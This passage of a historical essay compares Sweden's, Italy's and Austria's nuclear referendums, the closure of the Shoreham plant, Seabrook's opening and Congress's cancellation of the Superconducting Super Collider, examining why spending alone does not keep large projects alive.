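|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Use at most the 12 reactors running, finished or under construction, and phase them out as fast as the need for electricity, jobs and welfare allowed | 18.9% |
| 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of major new power plants | 39.1% |
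| 3 | Centre Party, Left Party Communists | Open no more reactors and close the six running ones within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | | 3.3% |

All three options in Sweden's 1980 referendum promised an end to nuclear power. They differed mainly on what would happen to the six reactors that had not yet started. Options 1 and 2, which allowed them to open, together won 58 percent of the vote. The referendum was advisory, but the parties in parliament had promised to respect the result, so the utilities could load fuel into the reactors that had been waiting for a decision. The last two of the six started up in 1985.

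Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor, assuming that a reactor starting in 1985 would work for about 25 years. The owners would lose almost nothing, because they would have to give up reactors only once they had worn out. The deadline also required no sacrifice from the politicians who set it, since few of them would still be in office. Meanwhile the 12 reactors came to supply between 40 and 50 percent of the country's electricity, and closing them became harder every year. Only two had closed by 2010, and by then Sweden was abandoning the phase-out. Arne Kaijser's chapter on the vote in Kirchhof's volume is titled "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power".

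The wording of the Swedish ballot probably helped the nuclear program. Option 3 combined closing the running reactors with abandoning the unfinished ones, so voters who wanted only to abandon the unfinished ones had no option to choose. Opponents of nuclear power who worried about jobs could vote for option 2 and still feel that they had voted for a phase-out. Austrians could not vote to open their plant for a limited period, such as 25 years, because the question on their ballot was only whether it could start.

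### Italy's three questions

Italian citizens can use a referendum only to repeal a law or part of one, so after Chernobyl, opponents of nuclear power could not ask voters to close the plants. They instead sought to repeal three provisions that the nuclear program relied on. The first let a committee of ministers choose a site for a plant if the regional government failed to do so in time. The second paid towns for hosting nuclear or coal plants. The third allowed ENEL, the state electricity company, to join nuclear projects abroad, such as the French fast reactor Superphénix.

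A snap election delayed the vote until November 8, 1987. About 65 percent of the electorate took part, and majorities of roughly 81, 80 and 72 percent voted for repeal. Italians had never before struck down a law by referendum. Legally, ENEL could still run its plants and build more wherever a region agreed, though it would have been harder to persuade a town to accept one without the payments. Voters elsewhere had repealed these payments, which were meant to create local defenders for the program.

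Italy's governing coalition turned the 1987 referendum into an exit from nuclear power. Bettino Craxi's Socialists, who depended on the Christian Democrats in government but competed with them for votes, had come out against nuclear power. The Christian Democrats had long supported it, but they advised a yes to repeal and so avoided being on the losing side. Among the governing parties, only the small Republicans and Liberals did much to defend nuclear power. After the vote, Prime Minister Giovanni Goria, a Christian Democrat, announced a five-year moratorium on new plants. In March 1988 his cabinet decided to resume work at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, where ENEL was building two large reactors. The Socialists and Social Democrats objected, and Goria resigned. The next government converted the site to burn oil and gas.

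Italy had opened four nuclear plants. One closed permanently in 1982, and Latina, an early British design, closed soon after the vote. The other two were Trino (260 megawatts) and Caorso (860 megawatts). Caorso had been in commercial service for less than five years when it stopped for refueling in October 1986, and it never restarted. In 1990 the committee of ministers ordered Trino and Caorso to close permanently. Italy had gone without power from either plant for about three years by then, so the order did not reduce the electricity supply. The two unfinished reactors at Montalto would have had a total capacity of about 1,960 megawatts, more than all the working plants combined.

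There is no reliable figure for the cost of Italy's exit from nuclear power. In 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government called the exit a terrible mistake that had cost more than 50 billion euros, but it was trying to win support for up to ten new reactors. The three plants and Montalto had a combined capacity of about 3,200 megawatts, so the claim works out at more than 15 billion euros per thousand megawatts, several times the price of a new reactor at the time. The figure must include other costs, such as decades of more expensive electricity. ENEL recovered its losses through charges on customers' electricity bills, which gave the company less reason to fight for its reactors. Voters rejected Berlusconi's plan for new reactors in a second referendum in 2011.

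### Whether voters are freer than legislators

One explanation for these reversals is that money already spent does not protect a program in a referendum. On this view, voters do not have contracts, unions and construction jobs to defend, as legislators do in their districts.

The Austrian vote supports this view. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes a campaign in which the governing party, organized labor and private employers were all on the losing side. These groups dominated Austrian economic policy, and the plant would have opened if parliament had voted along the same lines. But the builders at Zwentendorf had finished their work by 1978, and stood to lose mostly the chance to build more plants. Voters had economic interests too. Bayer notes that support was above average in industrial centers and weak in farming areas.

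Sweden is the strongest evidence against the claim. Its voters held no more contracts than Austria's, yet they chose to finish the program a year after Three Mile Island. Their stake was the electricity, since a Swede who worked at a paper mill or heated a house with electric radiators depended on the reactors already running. Options 1 and 2 explicitly mentioned jobs and welfare. Finishing also made economic sense. Completing the four nearly finished reactors would cost little compared with the value of the power they would produce over decades, especially just after the second oil shock had raised the price of the alternatives.

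| | Austria, 1978 | Sweden, 1980 | Italy, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ballot asked | Whether a finished plant could start | Which of three phase-outs to adopt | Whether to repeal three provisions on sites, local payments and foreign projects |
| Legal force | Binding | Advisory | Binding for those provisions only |
| Reactors built | One finished, none used | Six running, four finished or nearly so, two under construction | Three in service until 1986 or 1987, two under construction |
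| Nuclear share of electricity | None | About a quarter | Under 5 percent at its highest |
| Other sources | Hydropower, coal, oil and gas | Hydropower, imported oil and coal | Oil, gas, imports from France and Switzerland |
| What followed | The plant never opened | All 12 reactors ran | All plants closed by 1990 |

In these three countries, the more electricity people were already getting from reactors, the better the program did. Austrians had never received any from Zwentendorf, and much of their power came from rivers. Italians got very little from their plants and could buy more from their neighbors. Dependence on nuclear power explains the results better than the amount spent, because Austria had finished its plant while Sweden still had two reactors to build. However, three cases are too few to separate the effect of dependence from that of the ballot wording. The Swedish majority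 might have been much smaller if the choice had been only between opening the six new reactors and abandoning them, with no promise of a phase-out.

Italy also shows that legislators will give up contracts when doing so wins more votes. The referendum did not require Italy to abandon the Montalto nuclear plant, and Goria's cabinet tried to finish it. Politicians abandoned it because two coalition parties gained more from opposing nuclear power than from protecting the plant's builders.

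## The Shoreham nuclear plant, 1965 to 1994

The Shoreham nuclear plant stood on the north shore of Long Island, about 55 miles from New York City. Unlike Italy's Montalto plant, which was state-owned and still under construction when politicians gave it up, Shoreham was finished and belonged to a private utility, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO). LILCO had spent more than $5 billion, run the reactor at low power and won a federal license for full operation. It needed to spend very little more before the plant could sell electricity. Yet in 1989 it agreed to hand Shoreham to a state agency for one dollar, and the agency took the reactor apart. Shoreham is evidence that heavy spending does not reliably entrench a program.

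### From $65 million to $5.6 billion

LILCO announced the plant in April 1965. Electricity demand on Long Island was growing by more than 10 percent a year, and the federal Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, was urging utilities to build them, according to Bolger and Twarowski's *Nuclear Waste* (2009). Most of the estimates below come from the New York State Comptroller's review of the plant, *Staff Study* (1996). The 1977 estimate comes from *Power of the People*, a history of the dispute by the Long Island television station News 12.

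| Year of estimate | Size (megawatts) | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | About 500 | $65 million to $75 million | Not given |
| 1967 | 540 | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 | $560 million | 1977 |
| 1977 | 820 | More than $1 billion | 1980 |
| Final cost | 809 | $5.6 billion | Main construction ended in 1983 |

The cost estimate first rose when LILCO moved from preliminary plans to a specific reactor. It rose again when LILCO chose a larger reactor, expecting a bigger plant to produce cheaper power. That change increased capacity by half and the estimated cost by three-quarters.

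The plant's estimated cost more than doubled between 1969 and 1973, before construction began. Enlarging the plant had delayed the permit application by a year. Opponents then won a six-month postponement of the hearings, which lasted about three years. Davis (2018), in *Showdown at Shoreham*, an article published by the American Nuclear Society, quotes a 1982 brochure in which LILCO complained that opponents spent days reading newspaper articles aloud.

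The same brochure blames the later cost increases mostly on events outside the company. Federal safety rules kept changing, so LILCO had to redesign parts already installed, and removing one component often disturbed others. Contractors would not offer a fixed price for a design that might change, so LILCO had to pay their costs plus a fee. Inflation reached 10 percent a year. Parts arrived late, so crews worked out of order with whatever they had. In 1983 the crankshaft of one of the plant's emergency diesel generators broke during testing, which exposed a fault in similar machines at other plants.

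LILCO also borrowed heavily, and every delay added interest. Carrying costs came to $2 billion, or 36 percent of the final bill. Delay therefore caused much of Shoreham's overrun, regardless of who was responsible for it.

The brochure contains little about LILCO's own performance. In 1984 state auditors condemned "gross mismanagement" from almost the beginning of the project. In December 1985 the Public Service Commission, which sets utility rates in New York, ruled that management errors had caused $1.4 billion of the cost, a quarter of the total, and that customers should not pay it. Regulators facing angry customers had some reason to set the figure high, but even at that figure, most of the overrun had other causes.

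Cancelling the plant in the late 1970s would have saved more than $3.6 billion of its eventual $5.6 billion cost. The estimate had reached $2 billion by then, and LILCO had not yet spent all of that. Nobody at the company knew what the final cost would be, and the estimate made the remaining cost look far smaller than it was.

### Emergency planning as a veto point

In June 1979, just over two months after the Three Mile Island accident, about 15,000 people demonstrated at Shoreham, and police arrested 571 of them. In response to the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor licensing, extended emergency planning to ten miles around each plant and required operators to work out evacuation plans with state and local governments. A county's refusal to cooperate could now keep a sound plant from getting a license.

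People living east of the Shoreham plant on Long Island would have had to drive toward it to reach the mainland. On February 17, 1983, the Suffolk County Legislature resolved by 15 votes to 1 that the county could not be evacuated safely. Governor Mario Cuomo then ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored.

The legislature had once supported the plant by 16 to 2, according to Mike Dawidziak, a political consultant who worked with the opponents. The opponents had gone door to door and run their own candidates for county office. A 1984 poll by the newspaper Newsday found that nearly two-thirds of respondents did not want Shoreham to operate.

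The plant's safety was still in dispute. Matthew Cordaro, who ran LILCO's emergency planning, maintained that the company could protect everyone on the island. Stephen Musolino, a health physicist at nearby Brookhaven National Laboratory who lived next to the plant, said that a release of radiation could take days to develop and that neighbors could walk away in time. But Suffolk County only had to stay out of the planning, and did not need to persuade experts that evacuation was impossible.

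States could regulate the economics of nuclear power, but the federal government controlled radiation safety, so neither the county nor the state could simply ban Shoreham as dangerous. Local officials could achieve much the same effect by withholding police officers from an evacuation drill.

The delay was expensive for LILCO but cost the county very little. The *Final Report on the Establishment of a Public Power Model* (2023), from the New York State Legislative Commission on the Future of the Long Island Power Authority, puts the interest on Shoreham's debt at about $40 million a month after construction ended, nearly 20 times the $25 million a year that LILCO expected to spend on regulatory compliance. The commission gives a construction cost of about $4 billion, and interest during the delay probably explains much of the difference between that and the final $5.6 billion.

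LILCO tried to get around the refusal by writing its own emergency plan and having its employees act as emergency workers in drills. The company also got permission to run the reactor at up to 5 percent of its power, and began testing in the summer of 1985. Its managers thought that a full license was likely and that waiting would only add to the cost. The tests left Shoreham radioactive, unlike Zwentendorf, so closing it would require a costly cleanup.

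Hurricane Gloria in September 1985 and the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 then hardened opinion against the company. The hurricane left parts of Long Island without power for up to two weeks, while LILCO's chairman, William Catacosinos, stayed on vacation in Italy. Residents asked how a company that struggled to restore power would handle a nuclear accident.

### The two settlements

In October 1987 the NRC dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part in evacuation planning. This ended the veto that Suffolk County had used for more than four years, and LILCO could expect a license based on its own plan. Lochbaum (2012) notes in *Fission Stories #74* that the company eventually convinced federal emergency officials that its plan would work. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who had fought the plant and later ran the agency that dismantled it, said Shoreham would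 have operated commercially if the state had not made a deal.

New York, however, could also put pressure on LILCO by controlling its electricity rates or by taking it over. In September 1987 the Public Service Commission refused LILCO a rate increase, which an industry spokesman took to mean that the company would get no increase if Shoreham received a license. The legislature had already created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA) in July 1986 and authorized it to buy LILCO, or to seize its property by eminent domain if that would be cheaper for customers. The law also barred LIPA from running a nuclear plant on Long Island, so transferring Shoreham to LIPA meant closing it.

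In the spring of 1988 LIPA offered LILCO's shareholders $8.75, then $10, then $12 a share. The company's board rejected all three offers. Cuomo then set a deadline of midnight on May 25 for LILCO to give up the plant or face a $7.8 billion takeover bid, as Time reported that year. The two sides announced a deal about an hour and a half after the deadline.

Under the first settlement, described in the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant*, the state would buy the plant for one dollar, and LILCO could raise its rates by 5 percent a year for at least three years and perhaps ten. LILCO would keep seeking a license but would not run the reactor above its test level even if it got one. The deal depended on the company regaining an investment-grade credit rating, so that it could refinance $2 billion of debt at lower interest. It also needed approval from the Public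 Service Commission and, for some parts, the legislature. Critics called the deal too expensive for customers, and it lapsed without all the required approvals.

Suffolk County had sued LILCO under a federal racketeering law written to fight organized crime, and in December 1988 a jury found that the company had lied about Shoreham's progress to win rate increases. The judge later threw out the verdict, but opponents had already publicized it in their mailings.

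Cuomo and Catacosinos signed the second settlement on February 28, 1989. LILCO again agreed to sell the plant for one dollar and never to operate it. In return, the state would restore the company's financial health through rate increases over about ten years. The scheduled increases were hardly smaller than those critics had attacked in 1988. When the activists met at Stony Brook, some wanted to keep fighting. Peter Maniscalco, who had camped near the plant in protest, persuaded them otherwise, arguing that he had joined to stop Shoreham and that this deal did so.

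The NRC granted LILCO a full operating license on April 20, 1989, seven weeks after the company had promised not to operate the plant. LILCO's shareholders approved the sale of the plant to New York in June. *Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*, a law journal article, describes the purchase as New York's response to its failure to block the license and argues that such arrangements seriously undermine federal control of nuclear safety. The description is accurate, though New York paid LILCO not to run the plant and did not overrule the federal regulators' decision that it could.

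In June 1992, the Long Island Power Authority received approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to dismantle the reactor, and it finished the work by the end of 1994. Shoreham was the first commercial nuclear plant in the United States to be dismantled, and the cleanup met its budget.

### Who paid

LILCO's shareholders lost the $1.4 billion that regulators had disallowed, and they went five years without dividends worth about $1 billion by the company's estimate. The disallowed costs gave LILCO a federal tax deduction of more than $780 million, worth about $265 million at the 34 percent corporate rate then in force, so taxpayers across the country helped pay for the plant. LILCO said it would have received similar deductions for depreciation if Shoreham had operated.

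Customers paid much more. The settlement turned the remaining $4.2 billion into a regulatory asset, a sum that a utility may collect through future bills, and spread it over 40 years. Electric rates rose by 5.4 percent in February 1989, by 5 percent that December and again in 1990, and by about 4 percent in each of the next three years. Together, these increases raised rates by about 31 percent in under five years. In 1994 the average household paid $424 for Shoreham, almost a third of its electricity bill, and the average business paid $3,735. LILCO's rates that summer were nearly twice the national average.

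Customers also paid for closing the plant. Dismantling it cost $181.5 million, but related expenses brought the total to $965 million, including $115 million to dispose of the fuel and $418 million in taxes and payments in lieu of taxes.

The state took over much of LILCO in May 1998, when LIPA bought its electric grid and cut rates by 20 percent. LIPA borrowed billions of dollars for the purchase, which also refinanced the Shoreham debt, and its customers have been paying off the loans since. According to Newsday, $321 million of the charge for the purchase remained at the end of 2023, and LIPA was paying off about $111 million a year. At that rate the last payment would fall near the end of 2026, about 37 years after the one-dollar sale. LIPA's *Consideration of Approval of the 2024 Financial Report* (2025) still listed the charge. These sums cover the whole purchase, but Bolger and Twarowski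 attributed about half of LIPA's debt in 2009 to Shoreham.

The local school district lost a plant that had provided about $32 million of its roughly $40 million budget, according to a teacher there, and the low school taxes had drawn families to the area. Under Pierson's account of policy feedback, this kind of local dependence should protect a program. But the benefits went to one district, while people across the island faced higher bills and feared an accident.

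### Why LILCO held on, and how it got out

Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used Shoreham to study why organizations persist with failing projects, a question earlier researchers had asked almost entirely about individuals. They found support for a model in which the reasons for persisting change over time. In Staw and Ross's 1987 version, managers start a project because it looks profitable. When results turn bad, they continue partly to justify their earlier decisions and avoid embarrassment. Later, the organization has built so much around the project that stopping threatens the organization itself.

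LILCO's history fits this sequence fairly well. The plant made sense in 1965, when electricity demand was climbing fast. By 1985 the company had staked its survival on opening it, and that summer it contaminated the reactor in a test because it was confident of getting a license. Ross and Staw also wanted to explain how such episodes end, and this one ended through a negotiated agreement with New York State rather than because LILCO's managers changed their minds.

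The agreement worked because it changed who would bear the cost of stopping. LILCO's spending was not entirely sunk, because a regulated utility can usually recover the cost of a plant from its customers once the plant is running. If LILCO had abandoned Shoreham on its own, regulators might have barred it from recovering most of the $4.2 billion and penalized it for waiting too long. Houston Lighting & Power abandoned a planned reactor in 1982, and Texas regulators refused to let it recover $166 million of the $362 million it requested, on the grounds that it should have cancelled at least two and a half years earlier. Opening Shoreham was therefore LILCO's most plausible way to get its money back, so it had good financial reasons to persist even if its managers were not prone to the sunk-cost error.

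Once the state guaranteed that customers would repay the $4.2 billion whether or not the plant operated, LILCO had little reason to insist on running it. Cordaro, its former vice president, called the deal a "no-brainer" for LILCO, though not for its customers. Payment for closing reactors later became an issue in Germany too, where utilities sued over the loss of theirs. The finished plant was also worth less than its planners had hoped. Oil prices had collapsed in 1986, lowering the cost of power from LILCO's other plants, and by the early 1990s both LILCO and the State Energy Office believed that Long Island would need no more generating capacity until 2005.

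*Digging in the megaproject's graveyard* (Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli, 2023) looked for common causes among 30 large projects that their sponsors abandoned during construction, 18 of them nuclear plants. It sorted the causes into six groups: social and political, environmental, financial, regulatory, technological, and events beyond anyone's control. At least three of these, the political, financial and regulatory, were present at Shoreham. However, the sample includes no completed projects for comparison.

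### Seabrook, the plant that opened

Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, faced most of the same problems. A group of utilities led by Public Service Company of New Hampshire began building two reactors there in 1976, expecting both together to cost less than $1 billion. They abandoned the second when it was about a quarter built and finished the first in 1986, which had cost about $6.5 billion by the time it opened. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 demonstrators at the site, more than twice as many as at Shoreham two years later.

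The Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire stands about two miles from Massachusetts, and six Massachusetts towns lay inside its ten-mile emergency zone. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit evacuation plans for them. Several New Hampshire towns also refused to cooperate, but the state made plans for them. Seabrook's owners wrote their own plan for the Massachusetts towns, as LILCO had done for Shoreham.

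The 1987 rule change that weakened Cuomo's position also helped Seabrook, because it let the NRC assume that officials who refused to plan for an emergency would still do their best in a real one. In November 1988 President Reagan ordered federal agencies to help with planning where states would not. The NRC gave Seabrook a full license in March 1990, and the plant began commercial operation that August.

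Shoreham and Seabrook had cost similar amounts, and opponents of both had relied on the same veto until the NRC removed it. Afterward, Cuomo still had power over LILCO through its rates and the threat of a takeover. Dukakis had no comparable power over Seabrook's lead owner, which answered to regulators in New Hampshire, where Governor John Sununu strongly supported the plant. Seabrook also had owners in several states, so no government could have closed it by making a deal with one company, as New York did with LILCO.

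Financial distress does not explain why Shoreham closed while the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire opened. LILCO avoided bankruptcy by giving up Shoreham. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which was building Seabrook, had to open its plant to recover its investment, because a 1979 state law barred utilities from charging customers for a plant before it was in service. The company went bankrupt in January 1988, the first major American utility to do so since the Depression, but work toward a license continued because creditors had the best chance of being repaid if the reactor operated.

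New Hampshire's customers also paid for Seabrook. A neighboring company, Northeast Utilities, bought Public Service Company under an agreement with the state that allowed rate increases of 5.5 percent a year for seven years, or about 45 percent in all. Long Islanders paid on similar terms for Shoreham, which never produced electricity for sale, while Seabrook is still running.

Unlike Shoreham, Seabrook was on the mainland, with roads out in several directions, which may have made its opponents' case less persuasive. But federal officials accepted the evacuation plans for both plants, so geography alone does not explain why only one opened. If Seabrook had been built a few miles farther south, it would have been in Massachusetts, where Dukakis could have tried to use the state's utility regulators as Cuomo used New York's.

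## The Superconducting Super Collider, 1983 to 1993

The federal government was building the Superconducting Super Collider, so there was no private owner to make a deal with, as there had been when New York closed the Shoreham plant. Congress voted on the collider's funding every year, as it had for the supersonic transport, and ended the project in October 1993 with about a fifth of the work done.

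The collider was a particle accelerator near Waxahachie, Texas, about 30 miles south of Dallas. Some 10,000 superconducting magnets would have steered two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel and made them collide at 20 times the energy of any existing machine. Physicists would have searched the debris for new particles, especially the Higgs boson, which their theory needed to explain why other particles have mass.

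An advisory panel of physicists recommended the Super Collider in July 1983. That year CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had discovered the W and Z particles, which American physicists had hoped to find with Isabelle, an accelerator they were building on Long Island. They abandoned Isabelle in favor of a much larger machine. President Reagan approved the Super Collider in 1987, remembering a quarterback's advice to "throw deep", according to *October 1993*, a short history from the American Physical Society.

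### How $4.4 billion became $11 billion

The last estimate in the table comes from June 1993 testimony by Victor Rezendes of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The earlier estimates come from the Department of Energy, which ran the project.

| Date of estimate | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $4.4 billion, soon revised to $5.3 billion | 1996 |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Not given |
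| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | 2002 |

Most of the cost increase between 1989 and 1991 came from design changes. The original magnets had a four-centimeter opening for the beam. Better calculations of how many protons would stray from the beam led the new laboratory in Texas to ask for a wider opening, which meant redesigning the magnets. The laboratory also wanted to double the energy of the last of the smaller accelerators that fed the main ring, and to lengthen the ring by two miles.

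The changes added roughly $2 billion to the cost. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior accelerator physicist, suggested saving hundreds of millions by cutting the collision energy from 40 trillion electron volts to 35 trillion, but a panel of his colleagues unanimously kept the higher figure. Riordan (2016) argues in *A bridge too far* that the choice was partly political. CERN was planning a collider of 14 trillion electron volts in a tunnel it already had, and a smaller American machine would have encouraged Congress to ask why American physicists did not simply join the Europeans.

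The 1991 figure was too low from the start. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996), three groups had reviewed the new design and produced estimates from $8.4 billion to $11.8 billion, the highest from the department's own independent cost staff, and the department gave Congress a number below all three. The official figure also omitted about $1.2 billion in known costs, including most of the money for the detectors that would record the collisions. Department officials replied, correctly, that they had always left such items out of accelerator estimates, a practice GAO had criticized since 1986.

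The rest of the increase came from slower funding. President Clinton's first budget, in April 1993, asked for $640 million for the coming year but planned only $551 million for the next, and not much more for the two after that. The department expected this to delay the machine by three years and add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion to its cost. *Federal Research* (Rezendes 1993) reached its total of just over $11 billion by adding the omitted costs and the lower of these figures to $8.25 billion.

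At GAO's request, the laboratory had also calculated the effect of capping its annual funding. It would finish 18 months late with a cap of $650 million and never finish with a cap of $550 million, because overhead and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000. A department official objected that managers could reorganize the work to suit a smaller budget, which is partly true. But the calculation shows how a program can spend half a billion dollars a year without reducing the cost of finishing.

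Management problems made the project harder to defend. The prime contractor, Universities Research Association, was a nonprofit group of research universities with no system for running a project of this size. Its contract required a system that compared costs and progress with the plan, but the first monthly report did not appear until December 1992, and the data were still unreliable in June 1993. In one case, construction reports that had shown an overrun of $47.6 million were changed within a month to show none. Thomas Kirk, a physicist who helped close the laboratory, later said that the manager of the magnet team had no experience with magnets or cryogenics, and that the project's three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another.

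The Department of Energy had brought in engineers from the defense industry to impose order, and they clashed with the physicists. Riordan thinks the project was under better control by 1992, but too late to repair its reputation. The largest cost increases came from the redesign, the omissions and the slower funding, not from bad management. But because of bad management, nobody could give Congress a final cost that members trusted.

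By the time the collider was cancelled, the federal government had spent about $1.6 billion on it and Texas about $400 million. Crews had dug 17 shafts and 23.5 of the planned 87 kilometers of tunnel. Finishing it would have cost at least $9 billion more, which exceeded the Department of Energy's 1991 estimate for the whole machine. Judged by cost to complete, the $2 billion already spent had not strengthened the case for finishing the collider.

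### The technology pork barrel

A respectable theory implied that the collider should have survived anyway. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied the politics of six federal technology programs, including the supersonic transport, which Congress had cancelled in 1971. They argued that a research program has few political supporters while it consists of laboratory work. Once it starts building something large, it brings contracts to many congressional districts, and members vote to continue it for the sake of those contracts, even after the reasons for the program have gone. This is policy feedback again, but with a more exact prediction of when a program becomes protected and what that protection depends on.

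The economist Linda Cohen said in an interview with the journalist Anne Michaud (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*) that a government should treat early spending as a way to learn whether an idea will work, and rearrange the program if it probably will not. She said this did not happen in four of the six programs.

Cohen's example was the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, a demonstration plant designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. It seemed sensible in the 1960s, when electricity demand was growing fast, uranium looked scarce, and utilities were ordering ordinary reactors that would compete for it. By 1975, she said, none of this was still true. The government kept trying to build Clinch River for another eight years and cut research on breeder reactors to pay for it. She thought the attraction was the subcontracts, which went all over the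 country.

President Carter wanted to stop the Clinch River breeder reactor, largely because breeder reactors make plutonium, which other countries could turn into weapons. In November 1977 he vetoed a bill that included money for it. Congress gave the project $150 million for 1978 anyway, nearly twice the amount in the vetoed bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics*. The money was secured by Senators Howard Baker of Tennessee and Henry Jackson of Washington, who had earlier defended the supersonic transport.

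Reagan supported the reactor and Baker became majority leader, but the Senate voted to continue the project by only 48 to 46 in November 1981. It had already spent more than $1 billion, and construction had not begun. In 1982, after the House had removed the money, the Senate vote was 49 to 48 (*Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982), League of Conservation Voters, which opposed the plant). On October 26, 1983, the Senate voted 56 to 40 against the $1.5 billion needed to finish the reactor. By then the government had spent $1.6 billion over 13 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* attributes the defeat to a coalition of liberals, moderates and conservatives who considered the plant unnecessary and too expensive.

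Clinch River supports Cohen and Noll on delay, since it outlived its purpose by about eight years. It is weaker evidence for lasting protection. The reactor survived by two votes and then by one, and when it finally lost a vote, neither the subcontracts nor the majority leader could save it.

Twenty-six states competed to host the collider, and during the competition their members of Congress had a reason to support it. The Department of Energy chose Texas in 1988. In *Super Boondoggle*, Jeffreys (1992), an opponent of the project, quotes a *Congressional Quarterly* report that support had been nearly unanimous until then. This exaggerates the effect of the choice, because the House still voted 331 to 92 in 1989 to begin construction.

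The contracts also spread beyond Texas. Silvex, a metal-plating company with 80 employees in Westbrook, Maine, was about to receive work worth $65 million over four years. Large defense firms lobbied for the collider as military orders declined. Jeffreys warned that such companies would try to create dependents in as many districts as they could. He also quoted Representative Howard Wolpe of Michigan, who said the project seemed to have only two stages, "too soon to tell and too late to stop".

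GAO, Congress's auditing agency, also predicted in *Federal Research* (April 1992) that funding would become more likely to continue as the investment grew and construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries did not help pay. Two months later the House voted to cancel the project.

Spreading contracts widely protects a program only once the work has begun, because a member of Congress will fight harder for an open factory than for one a contractor has promised. Silvex's contract had not been signed when Congress acted, and mass production of the magnets, which would have employed people in many places, had not started. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which reported on science budgets, put the jobs affected at about 15,000 nationwide, but only about 2,000 people were working at the site or in Dallas. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* says the other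 13,000 jobs never materialized. The supersonic transport had the same weakness in 1971.

### The votes

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | House | End the project | 251 | 165 |
| June 1992 | House | End the project | 181 | 232 |
| August 3, 1992 | Senate | Limit its funds | 62 | 32 |
| June 24, 1993 | House | End the project | 150 | 280 |
| September 30, 1993 | Senate | End the project | 57 | 42 |
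| October 19, 1993 | House | Order negotiators to end the project | 143 | 282 |

In 1992 the House voted to end the project and the Senate voted to keep it. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee with members from both writes a single text. The House members usually come from the committee that handled the bill, and in this case most of them supported the collider. The final bill funded the project, which infuriated its opponents in the House.

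In 1993 the collider's opponents, led by Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat, and Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, prepared for a repeat of 1992. In August they wrote to Speaker Thomas Foley that they would try to defeat any bill containing money for the collider. Foley refused their request for seats on the conference committee because he did not want to set a precedent. The committee kept the full $640 million.

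The collider's money was part of a $22 billion bill for energy and water projects. Members normally had to accept or reject the whole bill, and rejecting it put at risk projects that many of them wanted for their own districts. But the House could also send the bill back to the negotiators. On October 19 John Myers of Indiana, a senior Republican who supported the collider, moved to do so without specific instructions and asked the House to end debate, which would have stopped anyone from changing his motion. The House refused by 264 to 159. Slattery could then offer his own version, telling the House negotiators to end the project, and it passed by 282 to 143. American Banker's *Again, House says no to Super Collider funds; bill returns to conferees* called the move highly unusual. As in 1971, the program lost once opponents could separate it from the rest of the bill.

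Two days later the conference met again, this time with Slattery and Boehlert in the room. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the collider's main defender, had come looking for a compromise, but after two hours he told reporters that the project was dead. The conference assigned the whole $640 million to shutting it down, and the Senate accepted the bill by 89 to 11. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*, Johnston complained that the country had lost its nerve after ten years and $2 billion. That was close to a sunk-cost argument, but the House had already decided. Clinton signed the bill with regret. The following March, according to GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider*, the department estimated that closing the project would cost $568 million, and Texas wanted another $539 million back for its investment. Congress therefore saved nothing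 in the first year but avoided spending at least $9 billion in the years after.

### What turned the House

Cost growth is the most common explanation for the collider's cancellation, and opponents cited it constantly. It probably made the project easier to oppose without determining when members of the House turned against it. The House supported the collider by a margin of 86 votes in 1991 and opposed it by 51 in 1992, while the official estimate stayed at about $8.3 billion. Higher estimates came later. In a discussion that Raddick reported for the American Physical Society, Kirk said that other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still been funded to completion.

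The federal deficit fits the timing much better. The June 1992 vote came about a week after the House had considered a constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget. Dennis Eckart of Ohio, who sponsored the proposal to end the collider, told supporters of the amendment that they could now put "our votes where our voices were", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992). After the June 1993 vote, the journal *Science* asked House members who had changed sides since the year before why they had done so. Most said they had been voting against the deficit and still approved of the project (Science's *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*). Politicians like to give that sort of answer, but it is consistent with how they voted. Since $640 million was only about a fifth of one percent of the roughly $300 billion deficit, the vote was mainly a way to show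 voters that Congress could cut something large and visible.

The elections of November 1992 brought in an unusually large class of new members, many of whom had promised to cut spending. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) counts 81 opponents of the collider among the 113 new members who took part in the key House vote. Without the new members, the October vote would still have gone against the collider, by 201 to 111. The House had already voted to end the project before they arrived, so they did not cause the defeat, but they made it larger, and its size convinced Johnston that he could not win by waiting.

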